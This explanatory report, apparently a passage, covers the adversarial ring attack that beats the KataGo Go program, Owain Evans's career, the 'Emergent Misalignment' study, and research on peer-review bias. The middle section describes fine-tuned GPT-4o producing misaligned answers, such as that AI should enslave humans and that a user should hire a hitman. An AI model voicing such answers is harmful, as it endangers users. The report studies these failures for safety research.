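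These predictions left out KataGo's search. The team also tried simulating the search, which worked better with an earlier version of the adversary and showed signs of helping when KataGo searches a lot. But it took far more computing, and it didn't improve the final version at the low search levels where the team had enough computing to test it. The adversary first trained against an early version of KataGo without search, then against stronger versions, and then against versions that searched more. Training took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, or 2,223 days on one V100, a data-centre chip.

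The first successful adversary won by exploiting the scoring rules. It took one corner, left a few stones in KataGo's much larger area, and passed. KataGo was far ahead and passed too, which ended the game. Human players would have treated the scattered stones as captured, but the Tromp–Taylor computer rules used for scoring treated them as alive. As a result, much of KataGo's area counted for neither side. When the team stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

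The team then trained an adversary against the corrected KataGo, and this adversary found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't drop until one move before KataGo loses the ring.

Wu suggested a reason in *Ars Technica article about go* (2022), a thread on a Go forum. The network may evaluate a group by following it in every direction and adding up the empty points beside it. A ring has no end, so the network would count the same points repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. Such rings are so rare in ordinary games that the mistake hardly ever matters. This is still a hypothesis. The team found that changing one stone to break a ring strongly affected a few signals in a late layer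 of the network, which fits Wu's account but doesn't show how the network counts.

The adversary's win rate fell as KataGo searched more:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 professionals, and with 4,096 visits per move it is superhuman. More search is not a practical defence against the adversary, because ten million visits take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. With only 50 games played at that setting, the adversary's true win rate could easily be anywhere from 58% to 84%. The adversary used 600 visits per move in these games and plays ordinary Go badly enough that amateurs beat it.

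### Repeating the trick by hand

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who had joined the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to build the rings without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot that other people ran. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*, which relied on the Financial Times, reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games in one series.

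Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. By contrast, in *Go Lives*, Lantz describes a match in which KataGo gave Shin Jinseo, the top human player, a two-stone head start. Shin lost the first game and won the next two.

Other people have since used the ring trick against several strong Go programs. The adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but both programs are superhuman, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

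### The authors and what they did

The published paper has eleven authors, mainly from MIT, UC Berkeley and FAR.AI. Tony Wang, a doctoral student at MIT, invented the adversary's search method and ran many of the experiments. Gleave managed the project and wrote the core of the paper. Tom Tseng of FAR.AI tested the adversary on other Go programs and ran many of the evaluations. Nora Belrose, Joseph Miller, Yawen Duan and Viktor Pogrebniak contributed code, early experiments and a website.

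The two Berkeley professors, Russell and Sergey Levine, gave guidance and general feedback, according to the paper's statement of contributions. Their role was modest, but the project drew on earlier work at Berkeley. In 2020 ICLR published a paper by Gleave, Michael Dennis, Levine, Russell and two others that used adversaries of this kind against other trained agents. Dennis also devised a Go position that KataGo misjudged, and this inspired the new project. An MIT professor, Nir Shavit, gave support and feedback but appears only in the acknowledgements.

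### Rejection by ICLR and acceptance by ICML

The team submitted the paper to ICLR 2023 as "Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs". That version included only the passing trick. In a workshop version, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) reported win rates above 99% against KataGo without search and above 80% when KataGo searched enough to be nearly superhuman.

ICLR released its reviews on 5 November 2022 and its decisions on 21 January 2023, according to Skoltech's *Lecture 16*. On 15 November, a member of the Go forum who had read the public reviews called them negative and said the authors were promising new experiments. In February the same person wrote that ICLR had rejected the paper. The posts don't include the scores or the reviewers' reasons, but the report is credible because ICML would not normally have published a paper that ICLR had accepted. ICLR accepted 32% of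 submissions that year, so rejection was not unusual.

Go players also objected in public. Wu considered the result valid and possibly interesting to machine learning researchers, but pointed out that it depended on scoring rules people do not use and worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all. One player complained in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* (2022), a thread on another forum, that the researchers had merely beaten "the server, or the ruleset". Another wanted to see a "true" attack on KataGo but was not sure it was possible.

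Pelrine was also a critic at first. In xutw21's Reddit thread *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Pelrine asked whether KataGo's training had ever required it to capture stones that were already lost. If not, the attack might show only that KataGo was playing by unfamiliar rules. Pelrine was not yet an author but later became the team's Go expert.

By 30 November the team had posted a new version with the ring attack, which answered both of Wu's points because it captures the ring under any scoring rules and works against heavy search. It is unclear whether ICLR's reviewers considered this version. Later revisions raised the win rate against a superhuman KataGo from about 77% to 97% and added Pelrine's games and the tests on other programs.

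ICML accepted the Go paper in 2023, and Gleave's CV lists it as an oral presentation. According to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2023 Venue Overview*, the conference received 6,538 submissions and accepted 1,828, 155 of them as oral presentations.

Levine and Russell co-wrote both the rejected and the accepted version, so their involvement cannot explain the different outcomes. The obvious explanation is that the attack had become much stronger. The rejection may have encouraged the improvement, but the authors were already promising new results during the review, and Go players were asking for them. Chance may also have mattered, because reviewers often disagree about the same paper. An earlier version even won a best paper award at a NeurIPS workshop on safety in 2022.

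The rejection shows that advice from two eminent professors did not guarantee acceptance, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of their names. The preprint was in the news by 2 November, three days before ICLR released the reviews, so many of the anonymous reviewers had probably formed a view before they could easily learn who wrote the paper. The team also did not submit a version without the professors, which might have done worse.

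### Who got the credit in the news

The first articles featured the universities prominently. Synced's *Befuddling AI Go Systems* (2022) credited MIT, UC Berkeley and FAR.AI, in that order. A DeepLearning.AI newsletter, *Champion Model Is No Go*, named the same three, using FAR.AI's original name. Ars Technica (2022) introduced Gleave as "a Ph.D. candidate at UC Berkeley". Vice, quoted in Mind Matters' *The Game-Playing AI Does Not Always Win, It Turns Out* (2022), identified Wang as an MIT doctoral student. The person who started the forum thread on rank inflation credited only "MIT researchers".

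Coverage three months later, after Pelrine's victories, had a different emphasis. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* credited "the research firm FAR AI" with designing the program that found the weakness. PC Gamer called FAR.AI a research company, and Asia Economy's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* called it a startup in California. All three wrongly described the nonprofit as a business, but they were all following the Financial Times, so they are not fully independent evidence.

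The change probably had more to do with the story than with the research. In November the news was a paper with authors from several institutions. In February it was a person who had beaten a machine, and reporters needed a short description of whoever had helped. They could accurately identify Gleave with either Berkeley or FAR.AI. In this case, a nonprofit with co-authors from famous universities still got a good deal of the attention, though a handful of articles cannot show how the press usually treats such projects.

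On 14 July 2023, FAR.AI published a summary by Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. Two weeks later, CHAI posted the text on its website as *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023). The CHAI post included the phrase "our new paper" and ended with an invitation to apply for jobs at FAR.AI, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that the two were the same organization.

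Individual authors can also lose credit when people copy an outdated citation. FAR.AI's web page for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* lists all eleven authors, but the citation it provides is for the ICLR submission. That citation uses the old title and leaves out Miller as well as Pelrine, whose victories made the news.

### Attempts to defend Go programs

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings. By the following May, the original adversary lost all 400 games against an updated KataGo that used search. The team then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits. They stopped training because of a conference deadline, although the win rate was still rising.

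*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. Four of its five authors, Tseng, Pelrine, Wang and Gleave, had worked on the original attack, and the fifth, Euan McLean of FAR.AI, was new. The title page lists FAR.AI, MIT and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, but not Berkeley. FAR.AI thus continued this research without Russell or Levine as co-authors, though Gleave had trained under Russell and Wang was still at MIT.

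The first defence was Wu's, which by then used more ring positions. A new adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. It exploited a rule against repeating earlier positions instead of using a ring. KataGo needlessly gave up two stones, and the rule then stopped it from recapturing. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more, but another adversary, which did use rings, won 56% of games against a May 2024 network even at 65,536 visits.

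For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. KataGo usually learned to defeat the adversaries it had already faced, as long as it could search a little. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits using another kind of ring. A person would find the new rings no harder to handle than the old ones, so KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular examples rather than the general idea.

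The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board and so might have trouble with a large ring. The team trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, to play Go. It was the first program of its type to reach professional strength, but it also lost to ring attacks.

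This makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that trains only against an equally strong copy of itself may never face an opponent that exploits the mistake.

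## Owain Evans's work from Oxford to Truthful AI

Owain Evans spent years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he founded Truthful AI, whereas Adam Gleave started FAR.AI as a doctoral candidate. Evans's career therefore gives a better idea of what a researcher keeps after leaving a university.

### Evans's posts by year

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2008–2015 | Doctoral student in philosophy at MIT |
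| 2015–2017 | Postdoctoral researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2017 to at least 2020 | Research scientist at the same institute |
| From 2019 | Research scientist at Ought, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco |
| 2019 | Visiting scholar at CHAI |
| 2023 | Research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute |
| By about 2024 | Head of a new research group in Berkeley and affiliate of CHAI |
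| 2025 | Director of Truthful AI and affiliate of CHAI |

The dates up to 2020 come mostly from Evans's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020), and the visit to CHAI is listed in a seminar announcement by the Schwartz Reisman Institute (2023) at the University of Toronto. Evans held the Oxford and Ought posts at the same time, so he had experience with nonprofit research before he ran a nonprofit.

He also left Oxford gradually. In April 2023, while he was still a research associate there, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants for a project he led on situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances. According to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support*, the grants totaled $408,971, went to three nonprofits, including BERI, and paid for salaries, office space and computing. A university would normally provide at least the office space. Good Ventures also lists a $1,652,076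 grant for Truthful AI, paid through another charity, Effective Ventures Foundation USA.

### The closure of the Oxford institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and had about 40 staff at its peak. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) reports that much of that money remained unspent because the faculty could process few new hires and later stopped hiring for the institute.

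Sandberg, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute for most of its existence, recalls that after the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account. In 2020 one of the institute's researchers wanted to expand a project forecasting the spread of COVID-19, and a donor offered to fund it. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. BERI exists largely to solve such problems.

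The faculty froze the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Most of this account comes from people who worked at the institute, and Oxford has said little except that it regularly reviews how it organizes research. Some insiders also blame the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that being uncooperative constantly hurt it, and Sandberg concedes that it put too little effort into university politics. The Global Priorities Institute, which was in the same faculty and had similar interests but a more conventional academic style, outlasted it. Universities therefore do not always stifle such research, but they can stop a group from spending money it already has.

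The staff were still reluctant to leave because they valued the Oxford name. One team did leave in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It became the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent organization that has done well since.

Evans's outside funding began a year before the closure, so the closure cannot have caused his move. The hiring freeze may have contributed, because he would have struggled to build a team at Oxford. His affiliation with CHAI now lets him list a university on his papers while a nonprofit employs his staff.

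### Three papers from different stages of the move

"TruthfulQA" tested whether language models repeat common misconceptions, and found that the larger models of the time did so more often. "The Reversal Curse" showed that a model trained on the statement that Olaf Scholz was Germany's ninth chancellor may still fail to answer who the ninth chancellor was. "Emergent Misalignment", the most recent of the three, found that training a model to write unsafe code can make it malicious in general.

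| | "TruthfulQA" | "The Reversal Curse" | "Emergent Misalignment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 2021 | 2023 | February 2025 |
| Peer-reviewed venue | ACL 2022, a conference on language processing | ICLR 2024 | ICML 2025, then *Nature* in 2026 |
| Authors | 3 | 7 | 8 at ICML, 9 in *Nature* |
| Evans's affiliation | Oxford | Oxford | Truthful AI and UC Berkeley |
| Other institutions | OpenAI | Vanderbilt, New York University, Sussex, Apollo Research and a British government AI safety body | Four universities, a second nonprofit and a British government institute |

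Evans listed Oxford as his affiliation on "The Reversal Curse" in the same year that nonprofits received the funding for his research on situational awareness. That affiliation did not show how far he had already moved from the university to nonprofit work.

Total citations would be a poor way to compare these institutions. "TruthfulQA" came out more than three years before "Emergent Misalignment", and AI developers still use it to test their models, so they have a reason to cite it whenever they report a score. "Emergent Misalignment" had 72 citations on Google Scholar a little over seven months after its preprint.

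### Training a model on insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and several later ones. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally behaves well, additional training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw and no warning. In one, the user wanted a function that copies a file, and the assistant's code copied the file but also let anyone on the system alter the copy. The team had filtered out explicit mentions of security, so a model could recognise the flaw only by understanding the code.

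GPT-4o had rarely written insecure code before this training, but afterwards it did so more than 80% of the time on similar tasks it had not seen.

The team then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They sampled many answers to each question because a model's answers can vary. An ordinary copy of GPT-4o rated how harmful each answer was from 0 to 100, and a similar check removed incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. These answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who had had enough of their husband hire a hitman.

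Three comparisons helped to narrow down the cause:

- Some models trained on secure code, in otherwise very similar examples.
- Others trained on the same insecure code, but this time the user had asked for the flaws, for example to teach a class on computer security.
- A third group trained to comply with harmful requests, which researchers call jailbreaking.

None of these models became misaligned in a similar way, so practice at coding was not the cause, and insecure code alone was not enough. The jailbroken models helped users who wanted to do harm. The insecure-code model usually still refused such users, but it volunteered harmful advice to people who had not asked for any.

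Betley and colleagues suspect that the assistant's apparent intent during training makes the difference, because slipping a flaw into a naive user's program is malicious, unlike supplying one on request. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans suggests that a model can more easily imitate a generally bad character than one who is malicious only about Python code and kind about everything else, because its initial training text contains few people of the second kind. He calls this explanation incomplete. One of *Nature*'s referees proposed a more mundane explanation, that a request for teaching material is such a strong sign of a harmless setting that it overrides whatever else the model has learned. The three comparisons don't rule this out.

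The figure of 20% also depends on the questions and the model. The team had selected these eight questions, and the rate was lower on 48 others it had fixed in advance. Weaker models were much less affected by the insecure code, while GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers about half the time. But the basic result doesn't depend on the exact rate, since the original model gave no such answers. Evans says that a small group did not predict the outcome when his team described the experiment to them.

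### What the university co-authors contributed

The article in *Nature* lists these affiliations:

| Author | Affiliation | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Betley | Truthful AI | Initial finding, experiments, writing |
| Niels Warncke | Center on Long-Term Risk, a London nonprofit | Experiments, writing |
| Anna Sztyber-Betley | Warsaw University of Technology | Initial finding, experiments, writing |
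| Daniel Tan | University College London | Experiments |
| Xuchan Bao | University of Toronto | Experiments |
| Martín Soto | UK AISI, a government institute | Discussion and advice |
| Megha Srivastava | Stanford University | Writing |
| Nathan Labenz | None | Discussion and advice |
| Owain Evans | Truthful AI and UC Berkeley | Supervision |

Three of the five people who built the datasets and ran the experiments listed a university affiliation, and one of them, Sztyber-Betley, made the initial finding with Betley. These university researchers had a much larger role than Russell and Levine, who gave general feedback on the Go paper.

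The universities' own contribution, if any, is less clear. Evans lists Tan and Bao, both doctoral students, among the people he has mentored, and Tan did this work as a MATS fellow. The two students may have brought skills from their doctorates, but a nonprofit's director supervised them on this project. Open Philanthropy funded Betley and Evans, OpenAI provided computing credits, and Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley, gave the team somewhere to work. The acknowledgements include no thanks to UC Berkeley, so it seems to be on the title page only because of Evans's affiliation.

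Srivastava's contribution looks more like academic expertise. She had co-written a 2023 paper on whether people write less secure code when an AI assistant helps them. She was not an author of the ICML version but joined for the *Nature* version, which had to reach a wider audience. The contributions statement credits her with some of the writing and none of the experiments.

Fractional counting gives universities half the credit for the *Nature* article and Truthful AI a sixth, even though Truthful AI employed the first author and the supervisor. If the other authors listed the same institutions at ICML, adding Srivastava as an author raised the universities' share from 44% to 50%. Most of the universities' credit goes to institutions that had no visible part in planning the research.

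### From preprint to *Nature*

*Nature* received a manuscript on 18 April 2025, two months after the preprint appeared. ICML chose the conference version for an oral presentation that summer. *Nature* accepted a revised article on 19 November and published it on 14 January 2026.

The article builds on the ICML paper and addresses three further questions. The first is whether the effect occurs without code. The team asked GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued sequences of numbers, then trained a fresh copy on the results without that instruction. The numbers often had unpleasant associations, such as 666. The new model also gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training examples.

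The team also tracked misalignment during the training of an open model from Alibaba. The insecure-code versions began to show more misalignment than the secure-code ones after about 40 training steps, while the models were still improving at the task, so stopping training early would not be a simple fix. They also found the effect in a raw language model that had never been trained to be a helpful assistant, so the effect does not require that training.

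The referees' first reports on Betley's *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* discuss all three sets of experiments, so the submitted version already included them. According to the published review file, the team then added comparison models, which showed almost no misalignment, to the number experiment and tested the effect of making GPT-4o's answers less random. It also reported the higher rates for GPT-4.1 and rewrote every section for readers outside the field.

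One referee found the result surprising and important, asked for a clearer account of why it mattered, and recommended acceptance after the first revision. Another still had "substantial reservations" after that revision, thinking that earlier research on how models refuse requests already explained the effect. This referee also disliked the word "emergent", which has a different meaning in the study of complex systems. The team replied that a model that stops refusing harmful requests is different from one that volunteers harm, and results from its own jailbroken models support this distinction. It first defended the word "emergent" on the weaker ground that other papers had already adopted it, and later added a longer argument based on how AI researchers use the term.

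The sceptical referee also wanted tests of possible defences and evidence from other subjects, such as medical advice. *Nature*'s editor let the team cite other papers for the evidence, and the team did the same for defences. Some of those papers came from Evans's own group, but the team also pointed to follow-up work published by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and to the 72 citations as further evidence of interest.

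Neither referee mentioned where any of the authors worked. If anything gave the paper standing during this review, it was probably the response to the preprint, much of which came from companies. The more favourable referee cited the follow-up work as a sign of the paper's significance. A nonprofit team can get that kind of support without a famous university, provided it posts its results early and others can repeat them.

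### How others credited the work

In a press release included in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, Springer Nature attributes the finding to "Jan Betley and colleagues". 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, introduces Evans as the director of Truthful AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists the article among its own research. By contrast, the first news reports about the Go paper credited MIT and Berkeley most prominently. The difference may be because the first author and the supervisor of the *Nature* article both worked mainly for Truthful AI.

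A university could also get sole credit for work it shared with another organization. Ough describes "TruthfulQA" as the work of Evans and two research scholars at the Oxford institute, and does not mention that one of the three was affiliated with OpenAI.

### A reputation that moved with the person

Evans published more often at the three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) as he left Oxford. His own list of papers, last updated in September 2025, includes one at these conferences between 2015 and 2023, not counting workshops, and seven in 2024 and 2025. The rise is less steep if other peer-reviewed conferences count, because he also had one paper each at AAAI, AAMAS and ACL in the earlier period. He had written two of the seven by 2023, while he was still affiliated with Oxford, and wrote the other five later.

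The increase had other causes besides the nonprofit. Language models had become much better and easier to experiment on, and interest in their safety had grown. Evans also had more help, since many of the more than 30 junior researchers he has mentored through MATS and other programs became his co-authors.

He also seems to have kept his reputation with funders when he moved. Open Philanthropy had been the Oxford institute's most important funder, and its grants for the new work named Evans as the leader, so it was presumably backing a researcher it already knew. Someone without those years at Oxford might not have received $1.65 million to start a group.

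Evans's career is weak evidence on whether a researcher can do without a university. He has kept an affiliation with Berkeley and still works with people who have university posts. People also notice his case because it went well, and a researcher who left Oxford and then struggled to publish would be much harder to find.

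## Whether university co-authors raise the chance of acceptance

Redwood got a paper into NeurIPS without a professor as a co-author, and Owain Evans published more at the main conferences as he left Oxford. Outsiders cannot calculate an acceptance rate from these cases because they do not know how many other papers the same people had rejected. Finding out whether university co-authors help would require comparing the papers that alignment nonprofits submit on their own with those they submit jointly, including the rejected ones. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

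Lists of accepted papers can't be used to compare the acceptance rates of joint papers and nonprofit-only papers, because they leave out rejected submissions. Suppose a conference publishes 20 joint papers and 10 by nonprofits alone. If the nonprofits had submitted 80 joint papers and 20 of their own, the acceptance rates would be 25% for joint papers and 50% for nonprofit-only papers. If they had submitted 40 and 100, the published list would be the same, but the rates would be 50% and 10%.

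*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examines 71 computer science conferences and finds that newcomers wrote a smaller share of the published papers at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names. This would matter to a young nonprofit if reviewers were turning newcomers away, but newcomers may also have submitted less often to those conferences.

### Building the comparison from ICLR

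ICLR is the best source of data because it makes rejected papers public, with their authors, reviews and scores. NeurIPS kept rejected papers' reviews private in 2021 unless the authors chose to release them. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) describes a public dataset of 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. A researcher would need to add the authors' institutions, which is feasible, since *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) uses institutions collected from OpenReview for almost 24,000 submissions. Older records are harder to use because those for 2019 and 2020 identify authors by email address, with no link to a profile that lists their employers, according to *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026).

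The researcher would then sort the nonprofits' submissions by whether they had a university co-author. Ideally, the researcher would also separate professors from doctoral students and decide in advance how to classify people like Lawrence Chan, who listed Berkeley as his affiliation but did the work at Redwood.

A comparison of acceptance rates also needs a rule for counting withdrawn papers. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) counts 11,213 accepted, 17,426 rejected and 7,474 withdrawn papers in the ICLR dataset, so the acceptance rate is 31% with withdrawals and 39% without. Authors often withdraw after bad reviews, and an experienced professor may be quicker to see that a paper has no chance. If so, leaving out withdrawn papers would make joint papers look more successful than they are. Counting papers withdrawn after review as failures would be safer.

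The two groups should also be similar in subject and year. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) reports that ICLR 2020 accepted 53% of a cluster of papers on one kind of adversarial attack and under 11% of a cluster on learning from few examples. If a nonprofit worked with professors on the first topic and alone on the second, this difference between topics would look like a large benefit of working with professors.

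Adding a professor to a paper also increases its number of authors. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) reports an average of 4.80 authors on accepted papers and 4.27 on rejected ones, so a joint paper might do better simply because more people worked on it.

A study measuring the total benefit of a co-author should not match papers on their reviewers' scores. If a professor makes a paper clearer, reviewers should give it a higher score, so comparing only papers with equal scores would leave that improvement out of the estimate. Comparing papers with equal scores is useful for a narrower question, whether the area chair favours certain authors after the reviewers have finished.

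None of this fully removes the selection effect. Comparing papers by the same lead researcher would help, though even one person's projects vary in quality.

### How many papers the test would need

Suppose nonprofits' own papers have a 25% chance of acceptance and joint papers have a 35% chance. Researchers usually want an 80% probability of detecting a real difference, called 80% power, and no more than a 5% probability of a false alarm when there is none. For two acceptance rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of submissions needed in each group is

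$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 25% and 35%, the formula gives about 326, and a slightly more careful version gives 329. Smaller differences take many more papers:

| Nonprofit alone | With a university co-author | Submissions needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45% | About 90 |
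| 25% | 35% | About 330 |
| 25% | 30% | About 1,250 |
| 25% | 27% | About 7,500 |

No single nonprofit writes enough papers to supply the 660 submissions needed, half of which would have to be joint papers. FAR.AI counted 13 peer-reviewed papers in its first 17 months. If it had submitted three papers for every one accepted, it would have needed about 24 years to reach 660 submissions.

Pooling papers from all the alignment nonprofits would make the test more feasible, but a theorem from MIRI and an experiment from Redwood do not have the same chance of acceptance at ICLR. Using reviewers' scores as the outcome would also help, because a score carries more information than a decision to accept or reject. If scores followed a bell curve and alone determined acceptance, an improvement equivalent to raising the acceptance rate from 25% to 35% would be detectable with about 190 papers in each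 group.

### How much depends on luck

The numbers are so large partly because acceptance depends a good deal on who reviews a paper. NeurIPS tested this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In the first test, in 2014, the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26%, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) by Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the conference that year.

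Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the second experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. In 2021 the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If each had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed about 35%. One committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, and accepted 15% of the papers the other rejected. For 24 papers, each committee's members agreed among themselves but reached the opposite conclusion from the other committee.

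ICLR has never run such an experiment on this scale, but Huang estimated from nine years of its public scores that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no clear sign that disagreement is increasing. The estimate may be a little low, because the same method understated disagreement at NeurIPS in 2021 under the assumption of the usual four reviewers.

A rejection followed by an acceptance, as with the Go paper, is therefore weak evidence of anything. About one in seven rejected papers would be accepted if a second committee reviewed them unchanged. The power calculation already accounts for this chance, since it treats each decision as a weighted coin toss.

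Acceptance also depends partly on luck, so authors who resubmit rejected papers have an advantage. A student has more reason to resubmit than a nonprofit researcher who has already posted the result online. University co-authors could therefore increase the number of papers a nonprofit eventually publishes without improving the chances of any single submission.

### When reviewers can see the names

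A university co-author might help because reviewers respect the name, or because the co-author knows how to write a paper that reviewers will accept. The best evidence about names comes from experiments in which only some reviewers saw who the authors were.

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. The organizers assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and institutions and two who could not. They used the second pair's ratings to estimate each paper's quality, then checked whether the first pair favoured certain authors when papers were of similar quality.

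Having an author from a university in the world's top 50 for computer science multiplied a paper's odds of a positive review by 1.58, which would raise a 25% chance to about 35%. The odds were multiplied by 1.63 for a famous author and by 2.10 for an author from one of four large technology companies.

Tomkins and colleagues also tested something closer to the difference between a nonprofit and an ordinary university. They called a paper academic if most of its authors worked at academic institutions, and they counted nonprofits as non-academic, along with companies and governments. Being academic multiplied the odds by 1.07, which is indistinguishable from no effect, but the uncertainty is wide, with plausible values from about 0.7 to 1.7. A single professor on a nonprofit team would not have made a paper count as academic, since the rule required a majority.

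The experiment may also overstate favouritism. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) points out that the experiment's statistical test can find bias where none exists, for example when the measure of quality is inaccurate. That is a concern here because the ratings of two reviewers who could not see the names correlated at only 0.38. If top universities do submit better papers, the ratings will miss some of the difference, and the part they miss will look like bias. Reviewers who saw names also asked to review different papers than those who did not, modestly preferring papers from top institutions.

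*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) held quality constant by using the same paper for every reviewer. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same university. A finance journal invited more than 3,300 people to review it and received 534 reports. In the main comparison, the invitation named neither author, and the manuscript then showed only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or neither.

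| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% |

This effect is very large, and the paper's quality cannot explain it because the text was identical. But both authors worked at Chapman University, so the experiment measured the effect of an author's fame rather than of a university affiliation. It is better evidence of how Stuart Russell's name might help a paper than of how a Berkeley doctoral student's affiliation might. It also involved only one paper in one field, and few alignment papers have a Nobel laureate among their authors.

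From 1987 to 1989, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to reviewers who either could or could not see the authors' names. According to Tomkins and colleagues, this made little difference for authors at the best and worst institutions, but authors at middling institutions and outside academia did better when reviewers saw their names. If the result for authors outside academia applied to machine learning, a nonprofit might have nothing to gain from hiding where its researchers work. But economists outside universities in the 1980s were a different group, and the blinding often failed. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) reports that 48.6% of reviewers correctly identified the authors.

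### Names at a double-blind conference

These experiments show how an author's name can affect reviewers who see it, but the main machine learning conferences hide names from reviewers. ICLR began doing so in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Barry Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) studied 5,027 ICLR submissions from before and after the change, divided into thirds by how often other researchers had cited their authors. After ICLR hid the names, the average score fell for the third with the most cited authors and did not change significantly for the other two.

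Acceptances did not change significantly, probably because many papers by well-known authors were good enough to be accepted without the extra points. The finding about scores is fairly fragile. Sun and colleagues found no effect in their initial analysis, which assumed that any bias would increase steadily with prestige, and found one only after splitting the papers into thirds. Comparing one year with the next also provides weaker evidence than an experiment, because the papers and reviewers changed too.

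Reviewers can find authors' names elsewhere even when the submission hides them. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked reviewers at two 2021 conferences whether they had deliberately searched online for a paper they were reviewing. Of those who answered, 36% said yes at ICML and 42% at EC, a smaller conference on economics and computation. Only 16% of ICML's reviewers answered, so the true figure there could be quite different, and reviewers who had searched may have been reluctant to admit it, even anonymously.

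Reviewers also come across preprints by accident. Rastogi and colleagues asked ICML reviewers about papers already on arXiv. Outside the review process, the reviewers had seen about 11% of those from the ten top-ranked institutions and 7% of the rest. At EC the overall figure was 20%, which Rastogi and colleagues attribute to a smaller, closer-knit field. Alignment is also a small field, so a reviewer who works on it has probably seen many of its preprints. If that reviewer also knows Redwood or FAR.AI well, the nonprofit's name could help or hurt as much as a university's.

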